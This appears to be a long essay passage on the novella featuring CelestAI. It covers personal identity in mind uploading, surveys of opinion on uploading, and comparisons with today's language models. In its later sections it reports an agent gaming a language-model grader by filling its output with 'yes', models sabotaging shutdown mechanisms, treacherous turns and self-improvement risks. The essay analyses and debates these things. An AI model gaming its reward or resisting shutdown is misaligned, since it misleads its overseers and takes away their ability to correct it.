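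Chalmers gives an argument for each side. For the first, suppose a scanner copies the brain of a man named Dave without harming him. There are now two conscious beings, BioDave in the chair and DigiDave in the computer. Most people would say that BioDave is Dave and keeps his friends and possessions, and that DigiDave is a copy. But if DigiDave isn't Dave while BioDave is alive, it is hard to see how destroying BioDave could turn DigiDave into Dave. On this argument, uploading that destroys the brain kills the person.

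On the other side, suppose surgeons replace 1% of Dave's brain each month with silicon circuits that behave exactly as the old tissue did. After 100 months his brain is entirely artificial. It is hard to believe that any one operation killed him, and if none did, he is still alive at the end. If he can survive the replacement over 100 months, he can presumably survive it over a few hours, or a few seconds. Instant replacement is the limit of that series, so he should survive that too.

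The two arguments can't both be right. Chalmers thinks the best reply to the second is that the intermediate stages matter, because Dave's identity carries over from each partly replaced brain to the next. Similarly, people call a ship the same ship after its crew replace its planks one at a time, but would call a replica built from scratch a new one. Wiley and Koene (2015), in *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy*, instead hold that gradual replacement and scan-and-copy preserve identity equally well. That reassures only people who already trust gradual replacement, because someone who is sure that a scan makes a mere copy could conclude that gradual replacement kills as well.

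Chalmers's preferred reply to the first argument is based on Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Parfit discussed a person whose two brain hemispheres end up in different bodies and both keep working well. The two resulting people can't both be identical to the original, because they aren't identical to each other, but it would be odd to count surviving twice as dying. Parfit concluded that identity isn't what matters. A person should care whether somebody in the future will be psychologically continuous with them, and there could be two such people. A bioethics paper, *Cryonics, euthanasia, and the doctrine of double effect*, applies this to uploading and concludes that a person might still survive without an organic body.

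In *Personal Identity and Uploading*, Mark Walker concedes more than Parfit but reaches a similar conclusion. If someone burns a copy of a novel, the novel still exists in other copies. Walker thinks uploading likewise loses the "token", the particular individual, but saves the "type", and that saving the type may be worth that loss. A reader who agrees could accept that David died and still not think of his upload as a murder.

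Chalmers leans towards thinking that a person survives destructive uploading, but he would hesitate to try it. He would be happy to upload gradually. CelestAI could presumably offer gradual uploading to anyone with the same worry, and this might persuade some of the people who keep refusing her.

### If David's body stayed alive

The theories come apart more clearly if CelestAI uses a harmless scanner.

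| What survival requires | David's upload in the story | If David's body stayed alive |
|---|---|---|
| The same living brain or body | David dies | David goes home, and Light Sparks is a copy |
| Psychological continuity | David survives | Both have an equal claim to be David |
| Being the closest successor | David survives as Light Sparks | David survives on Earth |
| Nothing, since continuity matters and identity doesn't (Parfit) | David keeps what matters | David keeps what matters, twice over |

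On the third view, a person survives as whoever is most closely related to them afterwards. This view gives the most comfortable answers, but it makes David's survival in Equestria depend on what happens to a body he has already left.

In the second column, David gets up from the chair and asks when the upload will start. CelestAI tells him that it has worked, that Light Sparks is already with Butterscotch, and that she now wants to dispose of him. Hardly anyone would agree to this, yet the main difference from the upload in the story is that the body dies a few minutes later. Someone who follows Parfit can answer that David would lose only those few minutes, since the rest of his mental life continues in Light Sparks. Chatoyance's Lavender has lost some minutes like these, since she can't remember her time in the centre.

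CelestAI also changes David during the upload, so that he can walk on four legs and finds ponies attractive. On a biological view these changes don't matter, because he is already dead. On a psychological view they count slightly against survival, since he keeps his memories, his friends and his love of puzzles. Chalmers thinks people could survive even a complete overhaul of their minds if it happened one part at a time, with reasonable continuity at every stage. CelestAI makes her changes all at once, so David's survival on this view depends on the changes being small. Lars's later change is more troubling because it reverses what he thought of the life he was leading, though he remembers asking for the change.

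Ryan's wife Amy, in *Veritas Vos Liberabit*, is harder to accept as a survivor because she died before anyone uploaded her. Chalmers calls rebuilding a person from brain scans, recordings, writings and other people's testimony "reconstructive uploading". An optimist would compare it to waking from a long coma, and a pessimist would call the result a copy at best. CelestAI also has to fill any gaps in the records, and she has a reason to fill them with whatever would please Ryan.

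### Would the ponies be conscious?

Philosophers are more pessimistic about uploading than about teletransportation, in which a machine destroys a person and builds an exact duplicate from new matter. In the later survey, 54% called uploading death, but only 40% said the same of teletransportation. The duplicate has a living brain, unlike an upload, so part of the extra opposition to uploading probably comes from doubt that a computer can be conscious.

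Biological theorists think that only living things can be conscious. Functionalists, including Chalmers, think any system can be conscious if its parts affect each other in the right pattern. He admits that nobody knows how a silicon system could be conscious, but points out that nobody knows how neurons produce consciousness either.

Chalmers argues mainly from gradual replacement, in which each new circuit does exactly what the old neuron did, so the person goes on behaving normally and saying that they feel fine. If their consciousness vanished all at once, replacing one tiny component would have switched off a whole mind. If it faded slowly, at some stage they would be seeing in black and white, say, while sincerely insisting that the colours were as bright as ever. Chalmers finds both possibilities very hard to believe, so he concludes that consciousness stays. He thinks a simulated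 mind would really be conscious, just as a simulated computer really is a computer, even though a simulated rainstorm isn't wet.

According to *Biostasis*, a research roadmap on preserving people for later revival, some researchers think it isn't enough to reproduce the behaviour of neurons. They think the machine's parts would need to interact physically as a brain's parts do, which might require hardware modelled on neurons. Chalmers's argument also covers only faithful copies, in which every working part has an exact stand-in. Chatoyance's CelestAI replaces most of the pattern to save memory, so if consciousness depended on a part that made no difference to behaviour, she might discard it.

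If the ponies aren't conscious, the ending is far worse than any dystopia readers have seen in it. CelestAI has killed every conscious being she could reach, and nobody enjoys Equestria, including the ponies she created and the six-limbed aliens. She might never notice, because Hanna's test for a human seems to depend on brain structure, and the ponies would still say they were happy.

Iceman rules out the possibility that Light Sparks isn't conscious within the story by describing his private thoughts, which presumably only a conscious being would have. But describing his thoughts can't show that he is David, because he would remember David's life whether or not he was the same person.

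### A bet that everyone makes together

David survives only if the upload is conscious and is him. If he thinks it is 80% likely to be conscious, and 50% likely to be him if it is conscious, his chance of surviving is 40%. Uploading could still be a good bet if he expects to live 50 more years on Earth, or a million in Equestria if he survives the upload. If he cares only about the expected number of years, he should upload as long as his chance of surviving is above 50 in a million, or 0.005%. For someone with a month to live, an even smaller chance would be enough.

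The same bet looks much worse for humanity as a whole. The uncertainty is about what persons and minds are, so the answer is likely to be the same for everybody who uploads by the same method. A 40% chance of survival then means a 40% chance that almost all of them live and a 60% chance that all of them die, rather than 40% of people surviving. A cautious species would keep some people back in case it was wrong, but CelestAI works hard to get everyone to upload.

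People couldn't learn the answer by asking those who had already uploaded, either. *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 22 people who work on preserving bodies or brains for future revival. One respondent pointed out that an enthusiast's emulation would still be enthusiastic simply because it was faithful, while a sceptic's would probably be distressed to learn what it was. Lavender feels this distress mildly on her first night.

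Of the 22 practitioners, 73% at least leaned towards thinking that an emulation would be a genuine revival, and 23% leaned the other way. They chose this line of work, so they are probably more hopeful than most people. McKenzie and colleagues add that people who expect to survive have more reason to worry about who controls the computer. CelestAI's power over Light Sparks endangers David only if Light Sparks is David, in which case David has put himself under her control for millions of years.

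### Who approves of uploading?

Psychologists have studied whether people think uploading is morally acceptable, which is a different question from whether they think anyone would survive it. *What makes people approve or condemn mind upload technology?* (Laakasuo, Drosinou and colleagues, 2018) reports four studies with 952 people in the United States and Finland. Participants read about a scientist who takes nanomachines that replace his neurons one by one and copy them to a computer. His body collapses, and he wakes up inside the computer.

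People who knew and liked science fiction approved more, while those who valued moral purity or were easily disgusted by sexual matters approved less. In one experiment, 160 visitors to a Finnish library read that the scientist's mind went into a computer, an android, a chimpanzee or an artificial brain. The destination made no detectable difference to approval, which suggests that a pony body might not put many people off. But with only about 40 readers per version, the experiment could have missed a modest effect.

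The researchers also tested whether uploading has so many supporters on LessWrong because they reason more carefully. Americans who enjoyed analytical thinking did approve of uploading more, but the link disappeared once the analysis took their views on purity into account. Approval may therefore depend more on how easily people are disgusted than on how rational they are.

In the third study, with 221 people, those who were more anxious about death tended to approve more of uploading. Laakasuo and colleagues also concluded that people don't see uploading as suicide, because those who condemned suicide were more accepting of uploading. That conclusion is doubtful because, according to the paper, high scores on its suicide scale mean approving of suicide, which would reverse the finding.

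*The dark path to eternal life* (Laakasuo, Repo and colleagues, 2021) tested 1,007 English-speaking adults with a version of the scenario based on a text by Yudkowsky. Machiavellianism, a readiness to manipulate others, predicted approval, but psychopathy did not. The worry behind the study was that ruthless people might upload first and use their new abilities against everyone else. There is little danger of this in Equestria, because CelestAI keeps all the power.

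*Would you exchange your soul for immortality?* (Laakasuo, Sundvall and colleagues, 2023) used the same participants to compare approval of uploading with beliefs about death. On a scale from 1 to 7, average approval was 4.58 among people who believed that the mind ends with the body, 4.21 among the unsure, and 3.91 among believers in an afterlife. People who felt that their lives mattered in the grand scheme of things also approved less. Greg in *Always Say No*, who wants to matter, fits this pattern, but the correlation was only −0.19, so many people don't fit it.

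All these studies make uploading look safer than the novella does. The scientist's neurons are replaced one at a time, which is the method Chalmers trusts most, and participants read that he wakes up. The later two papers use this scenario partly to avoid two copies of one person, so participants did not judge the case that troubles philosophers most. The wider public may be less keen. *Public Opinion on AI Safety* (Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis, 2023), a representative survey of 1,099 American adults, found general opposition to uploading.

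### Could a brain be copied at all?

*What are memories made of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2025) reports the largest survey of specialists, which collected answers from 312 neuroscientists in the autumn of 2024. About 70% agreed that long-term memories lie mainly in the connections between neurons and the strength of those connections. But the median respondent gave only a 40% chance that a well-preserved brain could in theory be enough to build an emulation with the original's memories. The median rose to 62% if researchers had also recorded the activity of that brain's cells while it was alive. CelestAI's situation is closer to the second case, since she works on living people.

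The median respondent gave a 50% chance of emulating a worm by about 2045, a mouse by 2065 and a human by 2125, and a 10% chance of emulating a human by 2075. These dates could be far too late if AI greatly speeds up neuroscience, as it does in the novella. The sample is also limited, because only 12% of the memory specialists and 7% of the other neuroscientists the team reached replied. Opinion was divided, and on the related question of whether at least some memories could be read from a preserved brain, answers clustered around 10% and 75%.

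The survey defined an emulation as a digital brain that copies the original's inner workings so closely that nobody could tell the two apart by their behaviour. Light Sparks might pass that test if we ignore the changes CelestAI made to him, but readers could still disagree about whether he was conscious and whether he was David.

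## How does CelestAI compare with the AI that has been built?

Nobody can copy a human brain yet, but several companies sell AI that talks to people, works for them and keeps them company, as CelestAI does in the story. Iceman created her in 2012, years before anyone built a large language model, the kind of AI behind today's chatbots.

### What Iceman took back

In November 2023, eleven years after the novella came out, Iceman published a post withdrawing it as a forecast. Iceman argued that language models work "nothing like" CelestAI because they have no explicit utility function, learn what people want from text, aren't agents that pursue aims in the world, and don't rewrite themselves.

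Hanna first gives CelestAI a goal with its terms defined, and CelestAI learns about people while pursuing it. Developers of language models work in nearly the opposite order. They start with a network of billions of adjustable numbers and have it guess the next word in an enormous amount of text. After each batch of guesses, a procedure called gradient descent adjusts the numbers slightly to make the network's guesses more accurate. The developers then train the network to behave as they want, after it has already learned a great deal about what people like, fear and object to. Its code doesn't state a goal, so a programmer can't cause an error by writing the goal slightly wrong.

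In comments on LessWrong, Iceman concluded more broadly that systems trained this way didn't look likely to FOOM or to take a "treacherous turn", which means behaving well until they are strong enough not to. Iceman also thought MIRI's decade of work on decision theory, the formal study of choice, seemed irrelevant if people were going to build AI with deep learning.

Iceman also wanted a higher standard of evidence. Computer security researchers often expect anyone who reports a flaw to demonstrate it, and Iceman thought people who worry about AI should likewise have an example before they believe in a danger. But a user called niplav pointed out that cryptographers held a conference on defending against quantum computers in 2006, when the best demonstration had factored the number 15. The cryptographers had good reason to start early because they had a theory that explained why a bigger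 machine would be dangerous. Iceman had come to doubt that LessWrong's theory of AI was that good.

Another user thought Iceman had lost track of the theory's timeline. The user argued that an AI can't FOOM until it can develop its own software without close help from a skilled human programmer, which the models of the time couldn't do. If so, the calm of 2023 was no evidence either way, because people who expected an intelligence explosion and people who didn't would both have predicted that calm.

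Contributors to TV Tropes agree that AI hasn't developed as it does in the story, but they list the novella under "Values Resonance", a heading for works whose concerns have come to seem more relevant. The rationalist essayist who complained in 2025 about readers wanting pony heaven also thinks Iceman's retraction was premature, mainly because a language model can become one part of a machine that plans.

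### A goal in plain English

Iceman's first two points belong to an older argument about genies. In an essay on wishes, Yudkowsky imagined someone asking a genie to get their mother out of a burning building, and the genie throwing her out of it. *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, a post about whether MIRI's old worries have held up, sets out the dispute that followed. Critics say language models have common sense and would carry the mother out safely, so MIRI should admit the problem was easier than it thought. Yudkowsky and his colleagues reply that they doubted whether anyone could make an AI care about human values, not whether it could understand them.

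CelestAI fits the reply better than the criticism. She understands Lars's complaint about coercion and human morality in general, but neither affects her score. Language models' skill at understanding people therefore doesn't by itself refute the novella.

Language models do change what Hanna could have done. According to the essayist, Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* assumed that programmers would have to turn an idea like happiness into code before any machine understood it, and that a machine that did understand it would be too powerful to correct. A language model understands such ideas while people can still retrain it, so developers can use ordinary words and rely on it to know roughly what they mean. Hanna needed a test that would sort humans from everything else. A developer today could write that the AI should never harm a thinking being, and the model would have some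 idea that this covers a six-limbed alien.

Developers now work in much this way. In January 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a constitution of about 22,000 words that explains how Claude should behave and why. In an earlier version of the method, a model compared possible answers against short principles, such as being as harmless and ethical as possible, and Anthropic trained it towards the answers that fitted best. The reasons in the newer document should help a model handle cases that the document doesn't cover. OpenAI publishes a similar document, the Model Spec. CelestAI, by contrast, never considers why a rule exists. When Lars objects, the conversation ends after she points to her definition of coercion.

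Iceman was right that people wouldn't write the goal as a formula and that models would learn values from text. But a model may not end up with the values in its constitution. The constitution describes what the company is aiming for, and the company then has to find out whether training has produced it.

Principles written in prose can also allow an outcome that their writer didn't want. When a LessWrong user proposed some additional principles for a constitution, a reader asked Claude whether an AI could follow them and still lead humanity somewhere bad. Claude described a future in which parents freely choose embryos with an AI's advice. After three or four generations, people have become easier for the AI to cooperate with, though nobody has lied to them or forced them. The user who proposed the principles replied that this was starting to sound acceptable. Readers disagree similarly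 about Iceman's ending, because somebody consents to each step and the AI influences every step.

Iceman had already joked about models learning from text. In the mock-solemn comment that called CelestAI more likely than a paperclip maximiser, Iceman said readers could check this by asking popular language models. The comment reads as if Iceman meant future models to learn from it. Another user replied in the same style that "through friendship and ponies" was an inaccurate summary of CelestAI's goal. The user said she would also satisfy people who didn't want to be ponies, since humans exist in the *My Little Pony* films. This argument would not have changed the CelestAI in the story, whose goal was fixed before anyone could argue with it, but it might very slightly influence a model trained on the page.

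### From predicting text to working alone

Iceman's third point, that models aren't agents, was a fair description of a system that has only learned to predict text. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* supports it for that case. Its writer and colleagues argued in early 2023 that training on prediction alone should produce a predictor, however large the model, and the writer thinks that much larger models have since confirmed this. The writer has lowered their estimate of the danger from this kind of training from 5–10% to 1–5%, but never expected it to be the main source of danger.

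Companies go beyond prediction by giving models tools, such as a web browser and a computer to run programs on. They also use reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task many times and training strengthens whatever earned a good score. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, measures the result with a "time horizon", the length of task that a model completes half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (March 2025) put the best model's horizon at about one hour and found that horizons had been doubling about every seven months. Models have become much more capable since.

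The hour is how long the task would take a skilled person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they can often write a program in one go and have less to look up. An agent five times as fast would finish an hour-long task in 12 minutes. It would have to choose a series of actions and carry them out without help, so Iceman's third point is clearly out of date.

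CelestAI works on a much longer timescale. She courts David for months before asking him for anything, and everything she does for hundreds of millions of years serves one goal. METR's figures also come mostly from software work, and nobody knows whether skill at software carries over to winning someone's trust.

The essayist's case against the retraction starts with the argument that an AI that plans far ahead has the same reason to resist being switched off as Omohundro's chess robot. The argument doesn't require anyone to write a utility function, only that the system look far ahead and pick the actions that best serve some aim.

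Such a planner could choose cruel actions even if a kind language model suggested the options. Suppose the planner picks whichever suggestion scores best, and the model suggests something cruel only once in 10,000 times, but the cruel suggestion scores highest. A planner that considers ten suggestions has about a 0.1% chance of finding a cruel one. A planner that considers 100,000 will almost certainly find one and choose it, even though the model is just as kind, because it searches through so many more suggestions.

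*An Explication of Alignment Optimism* raises a similar worry about reinforcement learning on long tasks. It argues that a lot of such training could still produce a planner with the wrong aims, even though Claude is nice and can discuss moral philosophy. The writer basically trusts current models, but mostly because they couldn't seize power, a reason Equestria Online's first players could also have given for trusting CelestAI.

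### Cheating

Reinforcement learning also teaches models to score well without doing the task. The essayist saw this when training an agent graded by another language model, which answered yes or no. The agent learned to fill its output with the word "yes", which made the grader more likely to answer "yes". At first the agent repeated the word only occasionally, but training strengthened the habit because it raised the agent's score.

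This is wireheading on a small scale. CelestAI is more trustworthy in one respect, because she never fakes her own score, but she does get around her restrictions. When she accepts Lars's drunken agreement, she follows the wording of the consent rule but defeats its purpose, much as a software agent might alter a test so that its faulty program passes.

The essayist found that stopping such a habit early can keep it from growing into a deliberate strategy, but thinks this only delays the problem, because an AI that plans well enough will notice that tampering with its reward is easier than doing a hard task. The essayist hopes that agents can learn to avoid this much as people learn to avoid heroin, which most could get but fear because of what it would do to them. An agent could begin with tasks whose results are easy to check, where cheating on one step ruins the whole plan. Developers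 also have a strong reason to solve the problem soon, because an agent that cheats isn't much use. The essayist puts the chance that a general AI would avoid wireheading at about 80%. Until the problem is solved, even rare cheating matters, since an agent that cheated on 1% of its tasks would have about a 63% chance of cheating at least once in 100 tasks.

The "yes" agent is a small example of the kind that Iceman asked for. It shows that a trained system with no utility function in its code can pursue a score at the expense of what people wanted. More alarmingly, Palisade Research, a group that tests AI for dangerous behaviour, reported that models sometimes sabotaged the mechanism for shutting them down. Neel Nanda, an AI researcher, investigated with a colleague and concluded that the models were just trying to finish the maths problems they had been given. When told that allowing the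 shutdown mattered more than finishing, the models stopped resisting. A member of Palisade's team replied that models sometimes resisted even when the instructions were clear about this priority. Neither example comes close to an AI trying to take over the world.

### Do models rewrite themselves?

CelestAI improves her own design without changing her goal. Iceman's fourth point was that language models do nothing like this. That is still literally true, since a commercial model doesn't redesign itself between conversations, and people decide when to train the next one.

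But AI already helps to build AI. Developers use models to write code, and Anthropic's constitutional method uses a model's own judgements about which answers are better as part of the training.

noosphere89 suggested on LessWrong that early AIs should be unable to change their own source code, since so many of the feared problems come from self-improvement. Another user thought an AI that can only build better successors with the same goals would be about as risky as one that edits itself. If that user is right, Iceman's fourth point is true but not very reassuring.

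CelestAI requires her successors to share her goal, so when she upgrades herself, the mistakes Hanna made in that goal carry over. By contrast, when Claude helps build a new model, Anthropic's staff still decide what the model's constitution should contain, and they can correct earlier mistakes. This safeguard weakens if they leave more of the checking to Claude.

The user who said that FOOM had to wait for AI programmers set a condition for it. Models get closer to meeting that condition as they take on longer programming tasks, so the next few years should test the theory in a way that 2023 couldn't. Even if AI research did speed up, it might take a while to tell which side was right, because a one-time speedup and a continuing one look the same after the first doubling. Suppose a new generation of models used to take 12 months. If AI doubles the pace once, every later generation takes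 6 months. If each generation halves the time needed for the next, they take 12 months, then 6, then 3, and any number of them would fit into two years, until the builders ran short of chips or something else.

In other ways the world looks less like the novella. The essayist points out that progress has depended more on huge amounts of hardware than on brilliant design, so a researcher like Hanna couldn't build such an AI with a small team and a toy company's budget. Several companies also have capable models, whereas CelestAI had destroyed her rivals by this stage. This is closer to what Robin Hanson expected than to what Yudkowsky did, although an intelligence explosion inside one company could still change that.

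### A product made to please

CelestAI first reaches David through a commercial game with a charming girl in it. Companies such as Replika and Character.AI now sell or host artificial friends and partners. Iceman has been more sympathetic to them than the novella might suggest. In a LessWrong post, Roman Leventov questioned whether AI partners were good for their users and called for limits on the companies. Iceman answered "Compared to what alternative?" and argued that many men were already suffering badly. Leventov replied that companies would earn a steady income by relieving the symptoms of loneliness while its causes, such as social isolation, went untreated.

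Iceman's question divides readers of the novella. David may be worse off with Butterscotch than with a human girlfriend, but better off than he would be alone in his room.

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu, Danry and colleagues randomly assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT for four weeks, by text or with one of two kinds of voice, and to talk about personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever they liked. People who used it more each day tended to be lonelier and more dependent on it, and to socialise less. But participants chose how long to talk, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use. There is better evidence about the effect of topic, because it was assigned at random. People assigned personal topics ended up slightly lonelier than those who could talk about anything, though they also tended to depend on the chatbot less. Every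 group used a chatbot, so the experiment can't show how users compare with people who have nobody to talk to, which is what Iceman wanted to know.

The philosopher Grace Helton thinks good results wouldn't be enough. In a friendship, each friend cares about the other for the other's own sake. Helton argues that a language model can't care in this way, and can't receive such care either, because it can work well or badly, as a tool can, but has no interests of its own. In *AI and the Degradation of the Human Capacity for Friendship* (2026), Helton concludes that some relationships that mimic friendship are bad in themselves, even if they never harm the user.

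By this standard, before David uploads he is attached to somebody who doesn't exist, but afterwards Butterscotch has interests of her own and could be a real friend. CelestAI wants David's values satisfied as part of her final goal, which looks a little like caring about him for his own sake, but it isn't clear that she has any interests for him to care about in return. Helton's argument would need revising if future language models turned out to have interests.

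The makers of today's AI companions have different incentives from CelestAI. She charges money because a business helps her reach people, and she would upload David for free. A company that charges by the month earns more from a customer who stays, even if the customer would be happier leaving. One LessWrong user gave this as a reason to run a small model on one's own computer, since Character.AI had been optimising its characters to hold people's attention. CelestAI is far more dangerous than these products, but she does want her customers to be satisfied.

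### Did the story spread belief in AI doom?

Two users, TurnTrout and JDP, first claimed that fan fiction, including this novella, led many people to fear AI. From this, noosphere89 concluded that if the case for doom rests on stories, it is fine to believe that the classic danger almost certainly doesn't exist. In noosphere89's view, the idea of AI doom spreads because it makes a good story, with the end of the world at stake, heroes and villains, and a superintelligence to supply the magic.

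One user called the claim that fiction was the foundation "pretty clearly false". Another, who does expect doom, had deliberately avoided reading the Harry Potter novel for fear of this kind of influence, and read little fiction. In response, noosphere89 accepted that the first user's circle didn't base its research on fan fiction, and limited the charge to LessWrong's many non-experts, who might be relying on stories without noticing.

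The narrower charge is plausible, but a person can believe something true for a bad reason. A reminder that the plot is fiction should only make people less worried about AI if they had been treating the plot as evidence.

Fiction can also make a belief look more widely shared than it is. Suppose 100 people read the novella and 10 of them find its picture of AI convincing. All 10 join a forum about it, along with 3 of the other 90. Now 77% of the forum's members find the picture convincing, although only 10% of the readers do. Agreement on a forum that recruits through stories is therefore weak evidence for a belief, however intelligent the members are.

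The essayist also says that people won over by Yudkowsky's essays and novel absorbed a whole philosophy over thousands of pages, so their belief doesn't rest on any single argument that could be refuted. The essayist thinks events have been discrediting that philosophy piece by piece, and puts the chance of a paperclip maximiser below 1%. But the essay considers several other disasters more likely, including engineered organisms that destroy the food supply, so someone who rejects the novella's account of how AI works can still have many reasons to worry.

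People who want to judge the danger of AI can now start from measurements such as METR's time horizons, which don't depend on Iceman's story. These measurements don't settle the largest question, which is whether an agent that can work alone and sometimes cheats will lead to one that nobody can stop. But they give newcomers something concrete to argue about, and developers can repeat them on the next model.
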